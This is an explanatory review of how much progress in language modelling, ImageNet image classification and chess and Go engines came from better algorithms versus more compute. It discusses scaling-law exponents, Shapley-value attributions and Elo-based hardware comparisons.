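Gundlach and colleagues' explanation is that the most important improvements help more at larger scales, so small experiments miss most of their value. They trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes and fitted a curve to each design's results. On a graph of the reducible part of the loss against training compute, with both axes logarithmic, the curves are straight lines that slope downward, and the transformer's is steeper. The horizontal distance between the lines is the compute-equivalent gain. This distance grows as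 the loss falls, which is why the gain was 7.9-fold at the higher of two loss targets and 29-fold at the lower one.

An LSTM needs more compute than a transformer to reach the same loss, and the ratio between the two grows with scale. In the fitted scaling laws, reducible loss falls in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is compute. The LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power 0.093 / 0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute multiplies the ratio by 10^0.39, or about 2.4.

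The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide compute between model size and data. An influential 2020 analysis by Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into model size. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate, which is now called the Chinchilla rule after their model. The two rules give similar results at modest scales but diverge for very large models. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the benefit of switching to the newer rule, assuming that developers had followed the older one until then.

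At the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their reconstruction has three parts:

| Source of the gain | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla rule | 3.7-fold |
| All improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6-fold |
| Total | 3,360-fold |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, and the transformer alone accounts for 72%. Ho and colleagues had credited the transformer with only a 7.2-fold gain, about a fifth of all algorithmic gains. In their equation, the transformer's advantage hardly grew with compute, so the yearly trend could include any further benefit from running transformers at larger scale.

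### One history, several shares

If the new method's line is steeper, the algorithmic share depends on which older method serves as the reference. Suppose nobody had invented anything after the transformer, and developers had only trained transformers with 1,000 times more compute. On Gundlach and colleagues' exponents, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM would have grown another 15-fold. Effective compute measured against the LSTM would therefore have grown about 15,000-fold, and the algorithmic share would be 28%, whereas it would be zero measured against the first transformer.

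In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) objects to calling the first result algorithmic progress, since the algorithms in such a case don't improve. Gundlach and colleagues give a similar example with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at twofold.

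Algorithms' share of progress also depends on the amount of compute used. For models trained with 10^16 operations, inventions made between 2012 and 2023 cut the compute needed by a factor of perhaps 20. That is a halving about every two and a half years, which is slower than Moore's law. At the scale of notable models in 2023, the same inventions cut the compute needed by a factor of 3,360, a halving every 11 months.

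It's less clear how far this undermines the original regression. Ho and colleagues' data include both small and large models from the same years, so in principle the fit can separate improvement over time from the benefits of scale, as a commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out. In practice, later models were usually larger, so the two are hard to tell apart. Ho and colleagues also tried equations in which the exponents could change over time, and these predicted unseen results almost as well as their preferred equation, so the data can't rule out scale-dependent improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that developers may have chosen methods that help more at larger scales because they expected compute to keep growing.

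### Five orders of magnitude

The 3,360-fold total is extrapolated from much smaller models. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and took roughly 2 × 10^17 operations to train. The reconstruction applies the lines fitted to those experiments to models trained with about 65,000 times more compute.

Small errors in the slopes change the total a lot over that distance. With the lines held in place at 10^16 operations, the total would be 485-fold if the gap between the two exponents were 25% smaller and 35,860-fold if it were 25% larger. The LSTM's slope is the less certain of the two, because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better-tuned LSTMs might have had a steeper line, which would shrink the transformer's advantage. Anson Ho, lead author on the 231-model study, also cautioned in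 Epoch AI's newsletter, in a piece about the first version of the paper, that the gain might grow at a different rate at larger scales.

Independent evidence supports the early part of the extrapolation. At 2017 levels of compute, the fitted lines put the transformer's advantage at about 77-fold. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated 20- to 50-fold from the translation results in the original transformer paper. In one comparison, the transformer matched or beat the best earlier English-to-French system while using 3.3 × 10^18 operations instead of 7.7 × 10^19. The growth in the advantage from about 8-fold in tiny models to tens of times in the models of 2017 is therefore well supported, but its further growth to several hundredfold has not been tested directly.

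Other omissions probably make the total too low. Gundlach and colleagues gave mixture-of-experts models a fixed twofold gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which that gain grows with compute. One estimates it at 7-fold for 10^22 operations and the other at 20-fold for 10^20. Another commenter on Byrnes's essay listed more than a dozen newer techniques that the ablations didn't cover. One of the paper's authors replied that these were outside its scope, which ends in 2023.

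### Current yearly rates

The newest experiment avoids extrapolation by using only small training runs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) took one public training recipe and one public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations and scored them on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. The compute needed for a given score fell 1.57-fold a year, and better data contributed more than better methods. They say one reason their figure is so far below Ho and colleagues' is that improvement depends on scale.

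Estimates from broader tests are much higher. Using a capability scale built from 38 tests, Ho and colleagues calculated the yearly gain in efficiency as e^(yearly rise in b / k), where b is the quality of algorithms and k is the effect of compute. With b rising by 0.297 a year and an average k of 0.168, the gain is about sixfold. Because k is in the exponent, small differences in it change the estimate a lot. Meta's Llama 2 models give a k of 0.20 and a gain of about fourfold a year, while its Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and about 20-fold. Across all the model families, the range is 1- to 50-fold.

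A simpler method takes one level of capability, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any before them, and draws a line through those models. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) estimates this way that the compute needed falls 16- to 60-fold a year. Its overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold. Such lines often rest on a handful of models, which can make them misleading. In an extreme example from Anson Ho, OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. A line through those two models would imply a gain of more than 200-million-fold a year.

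Ho's personal best guess, published in Epoch AI's newsletter, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. The table converts each rate into an algorithmic share, assuming training compute grows 4.1-fold a year. It includes Gundlach's estimate for models with fixed data and size.

| Source | What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Range | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Pretraining of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57-fold | 1.49–1.65 | 24% |
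| Gundlach | Training with fixed data and model size | 1.6-fold | Not given | 25% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Pretraining at 2023 scale, measured against LSTMs | 2.1-fold | 1.8–2.6 | 34% |
| Ho and colleagues | Text prediction, 231 models | 2.7-fold | 1.8–6.3 | 41% |
| Ho and colleagues | Capability scale, 38 tests | 6-fold | 1–50 | 56% |
| Anson Ho | Personal best guess for all training | 10-fold | 2–50 | 62% |
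| MIRI | Best guess from general capability scores | 20-fold | 2–200 | 68% |

Much of the spread arises because the estimates cover different stages of training. The first four rows describe pretraining, while the last three also include some of the gains from later stages. For frontier pretraining, the evidence reasonably supports an algorithmic share of 35 to 40%, if progress is measured against the methods of the early 2010s. For training as a whole, about half is a better guess, though a much less certain one. In *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware progress*, Eli Lifland estimates 55% and reports an informal estimate of about 50% from Anson Ho. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives algorithmic gains of 2- to 6-fold a year and compute growth of about 5-fold, which implies a share of 30 to 53%.

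*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the run-time price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. For open models alone, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware, it found an algorithmic gain of about threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats this as agreeing with the 2.7-fold rate for pretraining. Byrnes thinks the two rates have different causes. He attributes most of the fall in run-time costs to distillation, in which developers train a small, cheap model on the output of a large one. Distillation makes a given level of ability cheaper to run without necessarily making the best models cheaper to train, so the similarity between the rates is weak support for the pretraining figure.

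The largest gap in the evidence is on post-training, the work that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. It includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which produced the reasoning models that work through a problem before answering. Perplexity doesn't capture most of these gains because it only measures how well a model predicts text. Tests of ability capture them, but developers rarely publish how much compute they spent on post-training, so nobody can reliably calculate how fast its efficiency improves. Anson Ho reports that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold gain on science and mathematics questions, but this was a single jump, and the models also used much more compute at run time.

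Nobody has measured whether post-training gains grow with scale. Forethought suspects they do, because reinforcement learning works by rewarding successes and a model that is too small rarely succeeds.

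## How much of the progress in image classification came from algorithms?

On average, better algorithms account for roughly two-fifths of the improvement in image classification between 2012 and 2022. In the study behind this estimate, the share ranges from 25% to 71%, depending on which two systems are compared.

The main estimates all use ImageNet, a benchmark in which a program must assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. Researchers report either top-1 accuracy (how often the first guess is right) or top-5 accuracy (how often the right answer is among the top five guesses). In the annual contest built on ImageNet, the winners' top-5 error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, when AlexNet won, and to 2.25% in 2017, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). The organisers then retired the classification contest.

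### 44 times less compute for AlexNet's accuracy

Hernandez and Brown compared AlexNet with 15 later networks, mostly using public re-implementations with their suggested settings. For each network, they multiplied the operations per image by the number of training images and by the number of passes through those images needed to match AlexNet's 79.1% top-5 accuracy. The table shows the networks that set a new record for efficiency.

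| Network | Year | Reduction in passes | Reduction in operations per pass | Total gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11-fold | 0.38-fold | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 8.2-fold | 1.35-fold | 11-fold |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 3.8-fold | 5.5-fold | 21-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 4.5-fold | 5.5-fold | 25-fold |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22-fold | 2.0-fold | 44-fold |

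The 44-fold gain means the compute needed halved every 16 months. Some networks needed fewer passes through the training data, and others used less compute per pass. GoogLeNet used 2.6 times as many operations per pass as AlexNet, but needed only 8 passes instead of 90.

Hernandez and Brown credit several inventions, including a normalisation step and residual connections, which let signals skip layers. They tested only a few of these separately. Choosing the right network size also mattered. Shrinking one large network to suit AlexNet's accuracy made it 2.1 times more efficient.

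The 44-fold figure depends on details of training. AlexNet came within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30-fold. For every network except AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the learning-rate schedule, which sets how much the network changes at each step. This often made the newer networks look two to four times more efficient. But developers had tuned those networks for high final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly, so more tuning could only have raised the gain. The figure also excludes the compute used to search automatically for EfficientNet's design.

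The 20% share comes from comparing Hernandez and Brown's gain with the 300,000-fold growth in total compute. That growth describes the largest AI experiments in any field, including game-playing systems, so the 20% isn't really a share for image classification.

### One equation for 124 systems

Erdil and Besiroglu used published results instead of retraining anything. Their 124 systems include at most three from any paper, and they left out re-implementations and networks designed by automated search. They fitted this equation for top-1 accuracy:

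accuracy = σ(C) × σ(D)

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. C stands for effective compute and D for effective data, both on a logarithmic scale:

C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(data)

Compute and data are measured as multiples of what AlexNet used. The two curves are multiplied together, so a shortage of either compute or data limits accuracy. In the first line, a year of better algorithms has the same effect as a 2.8-fold increase in compute.

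Refitting the equation to many resampled versions of the data gave an average halving time of nine months for the compute needed, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. The yearly term for data was too small to distinguish from zero, so better algorithms seem to have saved compute more than data. But more than half of the systems were trained on the same images, which makes the data terms hard to estimate.

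The interval is wide enough to include Hernandez and Brown's 16 months. Erdil and Besiroglu attribute the gap partly to AlexNet's accuracy being an easy target. They also suggest that re-implementations of old networks benefited from newer software libraries. This second explanation is weaker because both studies mainly count operations, and faster libraries mostly complete the same operations sooner.

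### How the choice of systems changes the share

Erdil and Besiroglu used Shapley values to estimate how much of the improvement from one well-known system to another came from algorithms. Each cell shows that share for the improvement from the system on the left to the one at the top.

| | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-101 | BiT-L | ViT-H/14 | ViT-e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 64.9% | 70.6% | 40.8% | 43.7% | 41.6% |
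| ResNet-50 | – | – | 30.7% | 35.2% | 34.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 | – | – | 24.9% | 30.1% | 30.3% |

AlexNet, ResNet-50, ResNeXt-101 and BiT-L are convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. ViT-H/14 and ViT-e are Vision Transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words.

The shares differ mainly because compute and data grew at different rates. The equation assumes that algorithms improve at the same pace every year. Suppose two systems appeared four years apart and trained on the same images. Algorithms would account for 64% of the rise in C if the newer system used 10 times as much compute, but 37% if it used 1,000 times as much, even though the algorithms improved by the same amount in both cases.

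The drop from 71% to 25% is therefore not evidence that researchers were running out of ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu say their data, which come mostly from later years, are too poor to show whether the pace of algorithmic progress changed. Gundlach and colleagues found that the choice of reference model also matters for language models, but there it matters because the transformer's advantage grows with compute.

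Extra data explains none of the improvement from AlexNet to ResNet-50 or ResNeXt-101, because all three were trained on the same 1.28 million images. BiT-L and the Vision Transformers were first trained on much larger datasets, such as Google's JFT-300M, which has about 300 million images. Data accounts for about 12% of the improvement from AlexNet to BiT-L or ViT-H/14. Its share rises to 25% from ResNeXt-101 to ViT-H/14 and 28% from ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e, because these comparisons leave out the earlier gains made without extra data.

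The shares barely change when Erdil and Besiroglu measure improvement in log-odds instead of percentage points. For every pair that involves the later three systems, they change by less than two points. The published table appears to contain an error: it gives the improvement from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 as 24.0 points, while its other rows imply 17.6. This probably doesn't affect the shares, which come from the fitted equation.

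### Easy and hard targets

Erdil and Besiroglu also estimated how fast the compute requirement fell for different target accuracies. The middle column below shows the results of their equation for 2012 methods and ImageNet's 1.28 million images.

| Target top-1 accuracy | Compute needed with 2012 methods, relative to AlexNet | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.8 times | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 50 times | 7.5 months |
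| 80% | 100,000 times | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 450 million times | 5.4 months |
| 88% | Out of reach | 0.7 months |

With the data fixed, σ(D) is 0.86, so the 2012 methods could not exceed 86% accuracy with any amount of compute. A slightly better method needs far less compute to reach an accuracy just below such a limit, because it raises the limit. Any progress beyond the limit is attributed entirely to algorithms. At the lower target of 60%, however, the 2012 methods need less compute than AlexNet used.

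These are extrapolations, and Erdil and Besiroglu warn against trusting the equation far outside the range of their data. (The nine-month figure is an average over resampled data, so it needn't match any row.) The halving time varies more than tenfold across the table, but nearly all of that variation comes from the last row. Between 60% and 84%, it falls by less than a third. Hernandez and Brown's experiments also suggest that the target matters little in the middle of the range. They found a halving time of 17 months for ResNet-50's accuracy and 16 months for AlexNet's.

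Comparing individual networks by the compute they need to reach an easy accuracy target can be misleading. VGG-11, a 2014 design, needed 38% more compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy, but it eventually reached 87% top-5 accuracy, while AlexNet stopped at 79%.

### A 1989 network with modern methods

In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had designed in 1989 to read handwritten digits. The network has 9,760 parameters and learned from 7,291 small images. The original images are lost, so Karpathy shrank images from a later collection. He also made a modern version with newer training methods, such as shifting the images slightly and randomly switching off parts of the network during training. The table shows how many of 2,007 test digits each version got wrong.

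| | 7,291 training images | 50,000 training images |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 methods | 82 errors | 54 errors |
| Modern methods | 32 errors | 24 errors |

The modern methods removed 50 errors on the small dataset and 30 on the large one. Shapley values average these two figures, attributing 40 of the 58 errors removed, or 69%, to the methods and the rest to the extra images.

On the small dataset, the modern version used about 3.5 times as much training compute as the 1989 version, because it made 80 passes through the images instead of 23. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore aren't quite right to describe the improvement as needing no additional compute. But Karpathy found that extra passes did little for the 1989 methods on their own, so most of the improvement still came from the newer methods.

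Karpathy also tried a tiny Vision Transformer with about as many parameters and operations as the 1989 network, but it performed worse than the convolutional design. This was a quick trial by one person, but it fits the view that some newer designs help only at larger scales. He also thought that further large gains would have required a bigger network, and therefore a bigger computer than the 1989 researchers had.

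Vision Transformers do perform well at large scales. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced them, found that they needed two to four times less compute than ResNets, the family that includes ResNet-50, when both were pretrained on JFT-300M. Part of that advantage may come from the comparison with an older convolutional design. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) trained a convolutional design from 2021 on about 4 billion images. It reached 90.4% top-1 accuracy after roughly 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips, while a Vision Transformer that reached 90.2% would have needed an estimated 120,000.

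Smith and colleagues' design was well suited to those chips and included its own improvements over ResNets, so their result still reflects some algorithmic progress. It suggests that image classification could have reached about the same level without transformers, whereas in language modelling the switch to transformers appears to be the largest single source of algorithmic gains.

### Evidence since 2022

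No later study appears to have replaced the two main estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still used the nine-month figure for computer vision in October 2026. Newer work has instead measured individual improvements. For example, *Patch n' Pack* (2023) matched its best ordinary Vision Transformer with a quarter of the compute, mainly by training on more images with the same amount of compute.

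Some of the apparent progress in network design may come from better training, including additional data. In *Which Transformer to Favor*, Nauen, Palacio and colleagues (2023) retrained more than 45 image classifiers under the same conditions. Most had been presented by their designers as more efficient than the original Vision Transformer. Yet on three of four practical measures of speed and memory, no other model beat the original on both that measure and accuracy. Most designs also scored higher than in their original papers, by 0.85 points on average.

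The clearest recent measurement comes from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny images in ten categories. Jordan (2024), in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, reached 94% accuracy with 3.6 × 10^14 operations. The best method of 2011 reached 80.5% and used 26 times as many operations. Jordan therefore credits the entire improvement to algorithms. The logarithmic formula would put the algorithmic share above 100%, because compute fell.

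The accuracy target matters here too, since Jordan's methods needed 20 times more compute to reach 96% than 94%. The individual improvements also didn't multiply as they do in the simple model. One change to the network's starting values saved about three passes through the data in both of Jordan's tests. Adding it early cut training from 21 passes to about 18, a factor of 1.17, while removing it from the final method raised training from 9.9 passes to about 13, a factor of 1.29.

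People have kept lowering the record time for training on CIFAR-10, which was 1.98 seconds when *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* had AI models try to beat it. But these records can't give a new halving time for image classification as a whole, because the contest covers one small task and the times also depend on how well a program uses its chip.

The two main studies therefore describe classifiers built between 2012 and 2022. Since then, as Smith and colleagues note, the field has moved from training networks on ImageNet alone to adapting networks already trained on huge web datasets. The nine-month rate may no longer hold for these systems, and nobody has measured the rate for them. The nine-month rate can be compared with the 2012–2023 estimate for language models, but there is no vision figure to compare with the faster rates that researchers have since reported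 for language.

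## Did faster computers or better programs make chess and Go engines strong?

Both did, and their shares depend on how strong an engine has to be. Faster computers did more than better programs to lower the cost of playing at the level of 1995's engines. Better programs did more to produce the strength of today's engines, because the old programs gain little from modern hardware. The evidence comes from chess, which offers a cleaner test than Go because many old chess engines still run and nearly all of their compute is used at run time.

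### Better software, bigger computers and adaptation

A new chess engine may beat an old one on any computer, or only on a fast one. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (Christiano, 2021) therefore separates three causes of progress: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. The third is a scale-dependent improvement, like the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with scale.

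Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, offered up to $10,000 for an experiment with two parts:

1. Run an old engine on the hardware of its time, and find how little compute a new engine needs to beat it.
2. Run the new engine on the hardware of its time, and find how much compute the old engine needs to compete with it.

The first result measures how much better the new software is on the hardware the old software was written for. The second also includes the benefit of adapting software to newer hardware. Suppose the new engine could win with 1% of the old hardware's compute, while the old engine needed 10,000 times the new hardware's compute to win. The first gain would be 100-fold and the second 10,000-fold, so adaptation would account for a factor of 100.

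Chess programmers have disputed how much it matters to tune an engine to the speed of its computer. In the forum thread *Computer chess progress over say the last 20 years?*, one participant argued that an engine that does well in extremely fast games today would have done just as well on a computer 100 times slower, given 100 times as long. A programmer posting as bob replied that nobody tests which new ideas should be toned down or dropped for such fast games. If bob is right, a modern engine tuned for slow computers would beat an ordinary modern engine on them, and tests that use ordinary engines understate the gain from better software.

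### An old engine on a new computer

Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, ran Rebel 6, a leading engine of the mid-1990s, against Stockfish 13, a very strong open-source engine from 2021. In 1,911 games on a rented server, Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest, which implies a gap of 941 ± 63 Elo points. Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630, so Rebel's rating on the modern machine was about 2,689, compared with 2,415 on a Pentium 90 from 1994.

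The rating for the fourth combination, a new engine on the old computer, has to come from a different experiment. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, also from 2021, Hippke had Stockfish 8, a 2016 version, play against itself with less and less compute. Hippke estimated that the Pentium could search 90,000 positions per move, which would give Stockfish 8 a rating of about 2,870. Stockfish's measured speed on a similar Pentium suggests about 167,000 positions in 22.5 seconds, which would give a rating of about 2,990.

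| | Pentium 90 (1994) | Modern processor |
|---|---|---|
| Rebel 6 | 2,415 | 2,689 |
| Stockfish | About 2,870–2,990 (version 8, estimated) | 3,630 (version 13) |

The total improvement is 1,215 points. Hippke changed the hardware first, which attributes 274 points (23%) to hardware and 941 (77%) to the program. Changing the program first would attribute 455 to 575 points (37 to 47%) to the program and the rest to hardware. The program's Shapley value, which averages the two orders, is 57 to 62% of the total.

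Stockfish also seems to gain more from modern hardware than Rebel does. Part of the difference in the table comes from mixing two versions of Stockfish, but Stockfish 8 alone gained about 310 to 430 points over the same range of compute. This is some evidence of adaptation, though a gain of 310 points would be within the margin of error for Rebel's gain of 274.

The test has several weak points:

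- **Speed.** Hippke gives the modern budget as 17.5 million positions per move, about 200 times the old one. But the stated processor speed and time limit work out at only about 3 million, or 35 times the old budget. On the Stockfish 8 results, that would lower the modern engine's rating by about 50 points.
- **Rating lists.** Stockfish 13 had a rating of 3,544 on another list. Using that figure would cut the hardware gain from 274 points to 188.
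- **Memory.** Both engines had 128 megabytes, which was possible but uncommon on computers of Rebel's era. Hippke thinks memory is worth only a few points to Stockfish, while a commenter on Christiano's proposal thinks adaptation to larger memory matters a lot.
- **Stored knowledge.** Neither engine used an opening book or tables of solved endgames. Hippke puts the modern endgame tables at about 50 points and expects opening books to matter little.

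Comparing engines only eight years apart requires less extrapolation. Hippke found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13. Good desktop processors became about eight times faster over those years, which raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. The gap between the two versions was 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the developers' own tests, so Hippke attributed 30 to 50% of the progress to compute.

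That probably overstates compute's share. The gaps were measured with both versions on equal hardware, so the gain from faster computers has to be added to them. Using the gap from the independent list, the total gain is 568 points, 67% of it from better programs. The compute figures give a similar share for algorithms, 62.5%, when their 32-fold gain is compared with the 8-fold gain from hardware on a log scale.

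Hippke also had to slow Stockfish 13 about 27-fold to bring it level with Stockfish 3. This is close to 32, so adaptation may have mattered little over those eight years. But the 27-fold figure comes from only ten games, and all of these tests used fast time limits.

### Each doubling adds less

Doubling the compute helps a chess engine much more on a slow computer than on a fast one. Hippke's results for Stockfish 8 are noisy from one doubling to the next, so the table averages them over three doublings at a time.

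| Positions examined per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 to 34,000 | 1,903 to 2,716 | 271 |
| 34,000 to 273,000 | 2,716 to 3,030 | 105 |
| 273,000 to 2.2 million | 3,030 to 3,240 | 70 |
| 2.2 million to 17.5 million | 3,240 to 3,302 | 21 |

According to Hippke, each doubling of compute adds about 300 Elo points at very low compute and about 30 after ten doublings. The decline starts at different levels of compute in different engines. Houdini 3, from 2013, gained at least 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8's gains fell below 70 points at about 1 million.

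Single estimates of how much faster hardware helps usually come from the middle of this range. IBM's Deep Blue team expected a tenfold increase in speed to add 200 points, or 60 per doubling. Thompson and colleagues fitted a slope across different programs that works out at 73 points per doubling.

One reason for the decline is that a strong engine can sometimes draw even against perfect play. Regan explains in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* how this limits ratings. Suppose today's best engine could draw one game in ten against any opponent and lost the others. It would score 5%, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 510 points, so no opponent could be rated higher than that above it.

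### The 1995 championship and the strength of 2015

Because the number of points gained from doubling compute changes so much, the same improvement in software can equal very different amounts of compute. An old engine could make up a 200-point gap with 1.7 times the compute if each doubling added 271 points, but it would need more than 700 times the compute if each doubling added 21.

Christiano used Hippke's results to compare Stockfish 8 with Fritz, the program that won the world computer chess championship in 1995. A team could have won that championship while spending about 50 times less on compute than the winner if it had modern algorithms, or far more than 1,000 times less if it had modern hardware. If the hardware gain were exactly 1,000-fold, the algorithmic share would be 36%, so the actual share is smaller.

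The answer changes if the target is the playing strength of 2015. Christiano concluded that the old algorithms basically can't scale up to that level, so by this measure software gets nearly all of the credit, even though the engines and computers are the same.

Rebel would need far more compute to match Stockfish 13. On Hippke's figures, it gained 274 points from a 200-fold increase in compute, or about 36 points per doubling, and was still 941 points behind. Even if the gain per doubling stopped falling, closing that gap would take 26 more doublings, or about 70 million times as much compute. If the increase in compute was really 35-fold, Rebel would need about 200,000 times as much. Yet when Rebel searched 16 million positions per move, Stockfish 13 matched it with only 20,000, or 800 times fewer.

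The gain from software looks larger when the baseline is Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, than when it is Fritz. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second on 480 special-purpose chess chips. Stockfish 8 reached a rating of 2,850, roughly Kasparov's, by examining about 83,000 positions per move. Deep Blue could examine that many in less than half a millisecond.

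Hippke's earlier test, *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), suggested that Stockfish 8 could play at Kasparov's level on a desktop computer from 1994. The 2021 version used measured chess speeds instead of general processor benchmarks and moved the date to 1997. Ordinary computers running the programs of their own time reached that level around 2006, so better software would have saved about ten years. The speed assigned to each year is uncertain by a factor of a few, and Hippke simulated the old machines by limiting the search instead of running Stockfish on them.

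Regan cites a more direct demonstration from 2014, in which an engine running on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware 50 times faster.

### Why published shares for chess differ

By several estimates, hardware accounts for about two-thirds of the progress in chess engines. Erdil and Besiroglu report that Adamczewski (2022) studied the improvement of chess engines at a fixed clock speed and found hardware about twice as important as software. VandeWettering (2014), in *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?*, describes a similar result from Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty. On the same computer, the 2010 version of Crafty was 360 points stronger than the 1995 version. Hyatt estimated that hardware had become about 1,000 times faster, or ten doublings, at 80 points each. On that estimate, hardware added 800 points, and algorithms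 account for 31% of the total gain.

Hyatt thought both numbers were too high but expected their ratio to hold. However, if each doubling adds fewer points on faster computers, assuming 80 points for every doubling may overstate hardware's contribution.

In Hippke's first rough estimate, software accounted for about 70% of the improvement and faster computers for about 30%. Stockfish had gained about 700 points in eight years at constant compute, and faster computers had added about 375. (Hippke at first gave the larger share to compute by mistake, and wrote that compute had grown 400-fold, but 375 points corresponds to about 40-fold at the assumed 70 points per doubling.) Hippke probably overestimated both gains. The 700 points come from matches between versions of Stockfish, which exaggerate progress, and Hippke later found that desktop processors had improved only eightfold over a similar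 period.

| Comparison | Algorithmic share |
|---|---|
| Crafty, 1995–2010 (Hyatt) | 31% |
| History of chess engines (Adamczewski) | About 33% |
| Fritz and Stockfish 8, at 1995 strength (Christiano) | Below 36% |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish, average of both orders | 57–62% |
| Stockfish 3 and 13, 2013–2021 | 63–67% |
| Stockfish, rough estimate for eight years (Hippke) | About 70% |

Much of the disagreement between Hyatt and Hippke comes from the programs and periods they chose. Crafty gained about 24 points a year from software and 53 from hardware. Between 2013 and 2021, when desktop processors improved more slowly, Stockfish gained about 47 a year from software and 24 from hardware. Stockfish also has a large community of developers, while Crafty is mainly the work of one author and so may have improved less than the best programs in the field.

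Adamczewski's result could have a similar explanation, since it covers the history of chess engines and not just a period when Stockfish was improving quickly. The result also agrees with Christiano's comparison at 1995 strength. Hippke's 70:30 split describes a recent period of rapid progress, so it can't be applied to the whole history of chess engines.

The tests also leave out the newest engines. Stockfish began using a small neural network to judge positions in 2020. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a study of how research effort turns into better technology, shows a jump in Stockfish's efficiency that year. The study converts rating gains into compute at a fixed rate of about 99 points per doubling. At that rate, the gap between Stockfish 3 and 13 would be equal to a 14-fold increase in compute on the independent list and an 83-fold increase in the developers' tests. Hippke's direct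 comparison gave a 32-fold increase.

Engines have kept improving since then. *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), published by the Swedish Chess Computer Association, rates Wasp 6.5 at 3,433 points, 55 more than the previous version the association had tested. *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look* (2026) cites Stockfish 19, six major versions after the one Hippke tested. The 2021 shares can't simply be applied to Stockfish 19, because newer engines rely on networks whose training also takes compute.

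### From hand-written Go programs to AlphaGo

Go is harder to search than chess. After each player has moved once, a chess game can be in any of 400 positions and a Go game in any of more than 130,000. Early Go programs therefore relied heavily on hand-written rules and patterns, and usually ran on a single ordinary computer. According to AI Impacts, Go programs improved by about one stone a year over three decades. A stone is an extra piece that the weaker player places at the start.

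In 2006, programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many partly random games from the current position and concentrates on the most promising moves. Programs could now use extra processors to simulate more games and play better. In 2008, the Go program MoGo used 800 processor cores to beat a professional who had given it a nine-stone handicap.

DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this kind of search with neural networks that suggested moves and judged positions. It beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo used about 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue, with roughly 75 times as many processors, each 100 times better. The comparison is crude because Deep Blue's chess chips and AlphaGo's processors did very different work.

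Go programs improved after that for reasons besides more compute. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, from 2017, won all 100 games against the AlphaGo version that beat Lee, while running on four of Google's TPU chips instead of 48. But these chip counts cover only the compute used during play, and AlphaGo Zero's strength also depended on a large amount of training.

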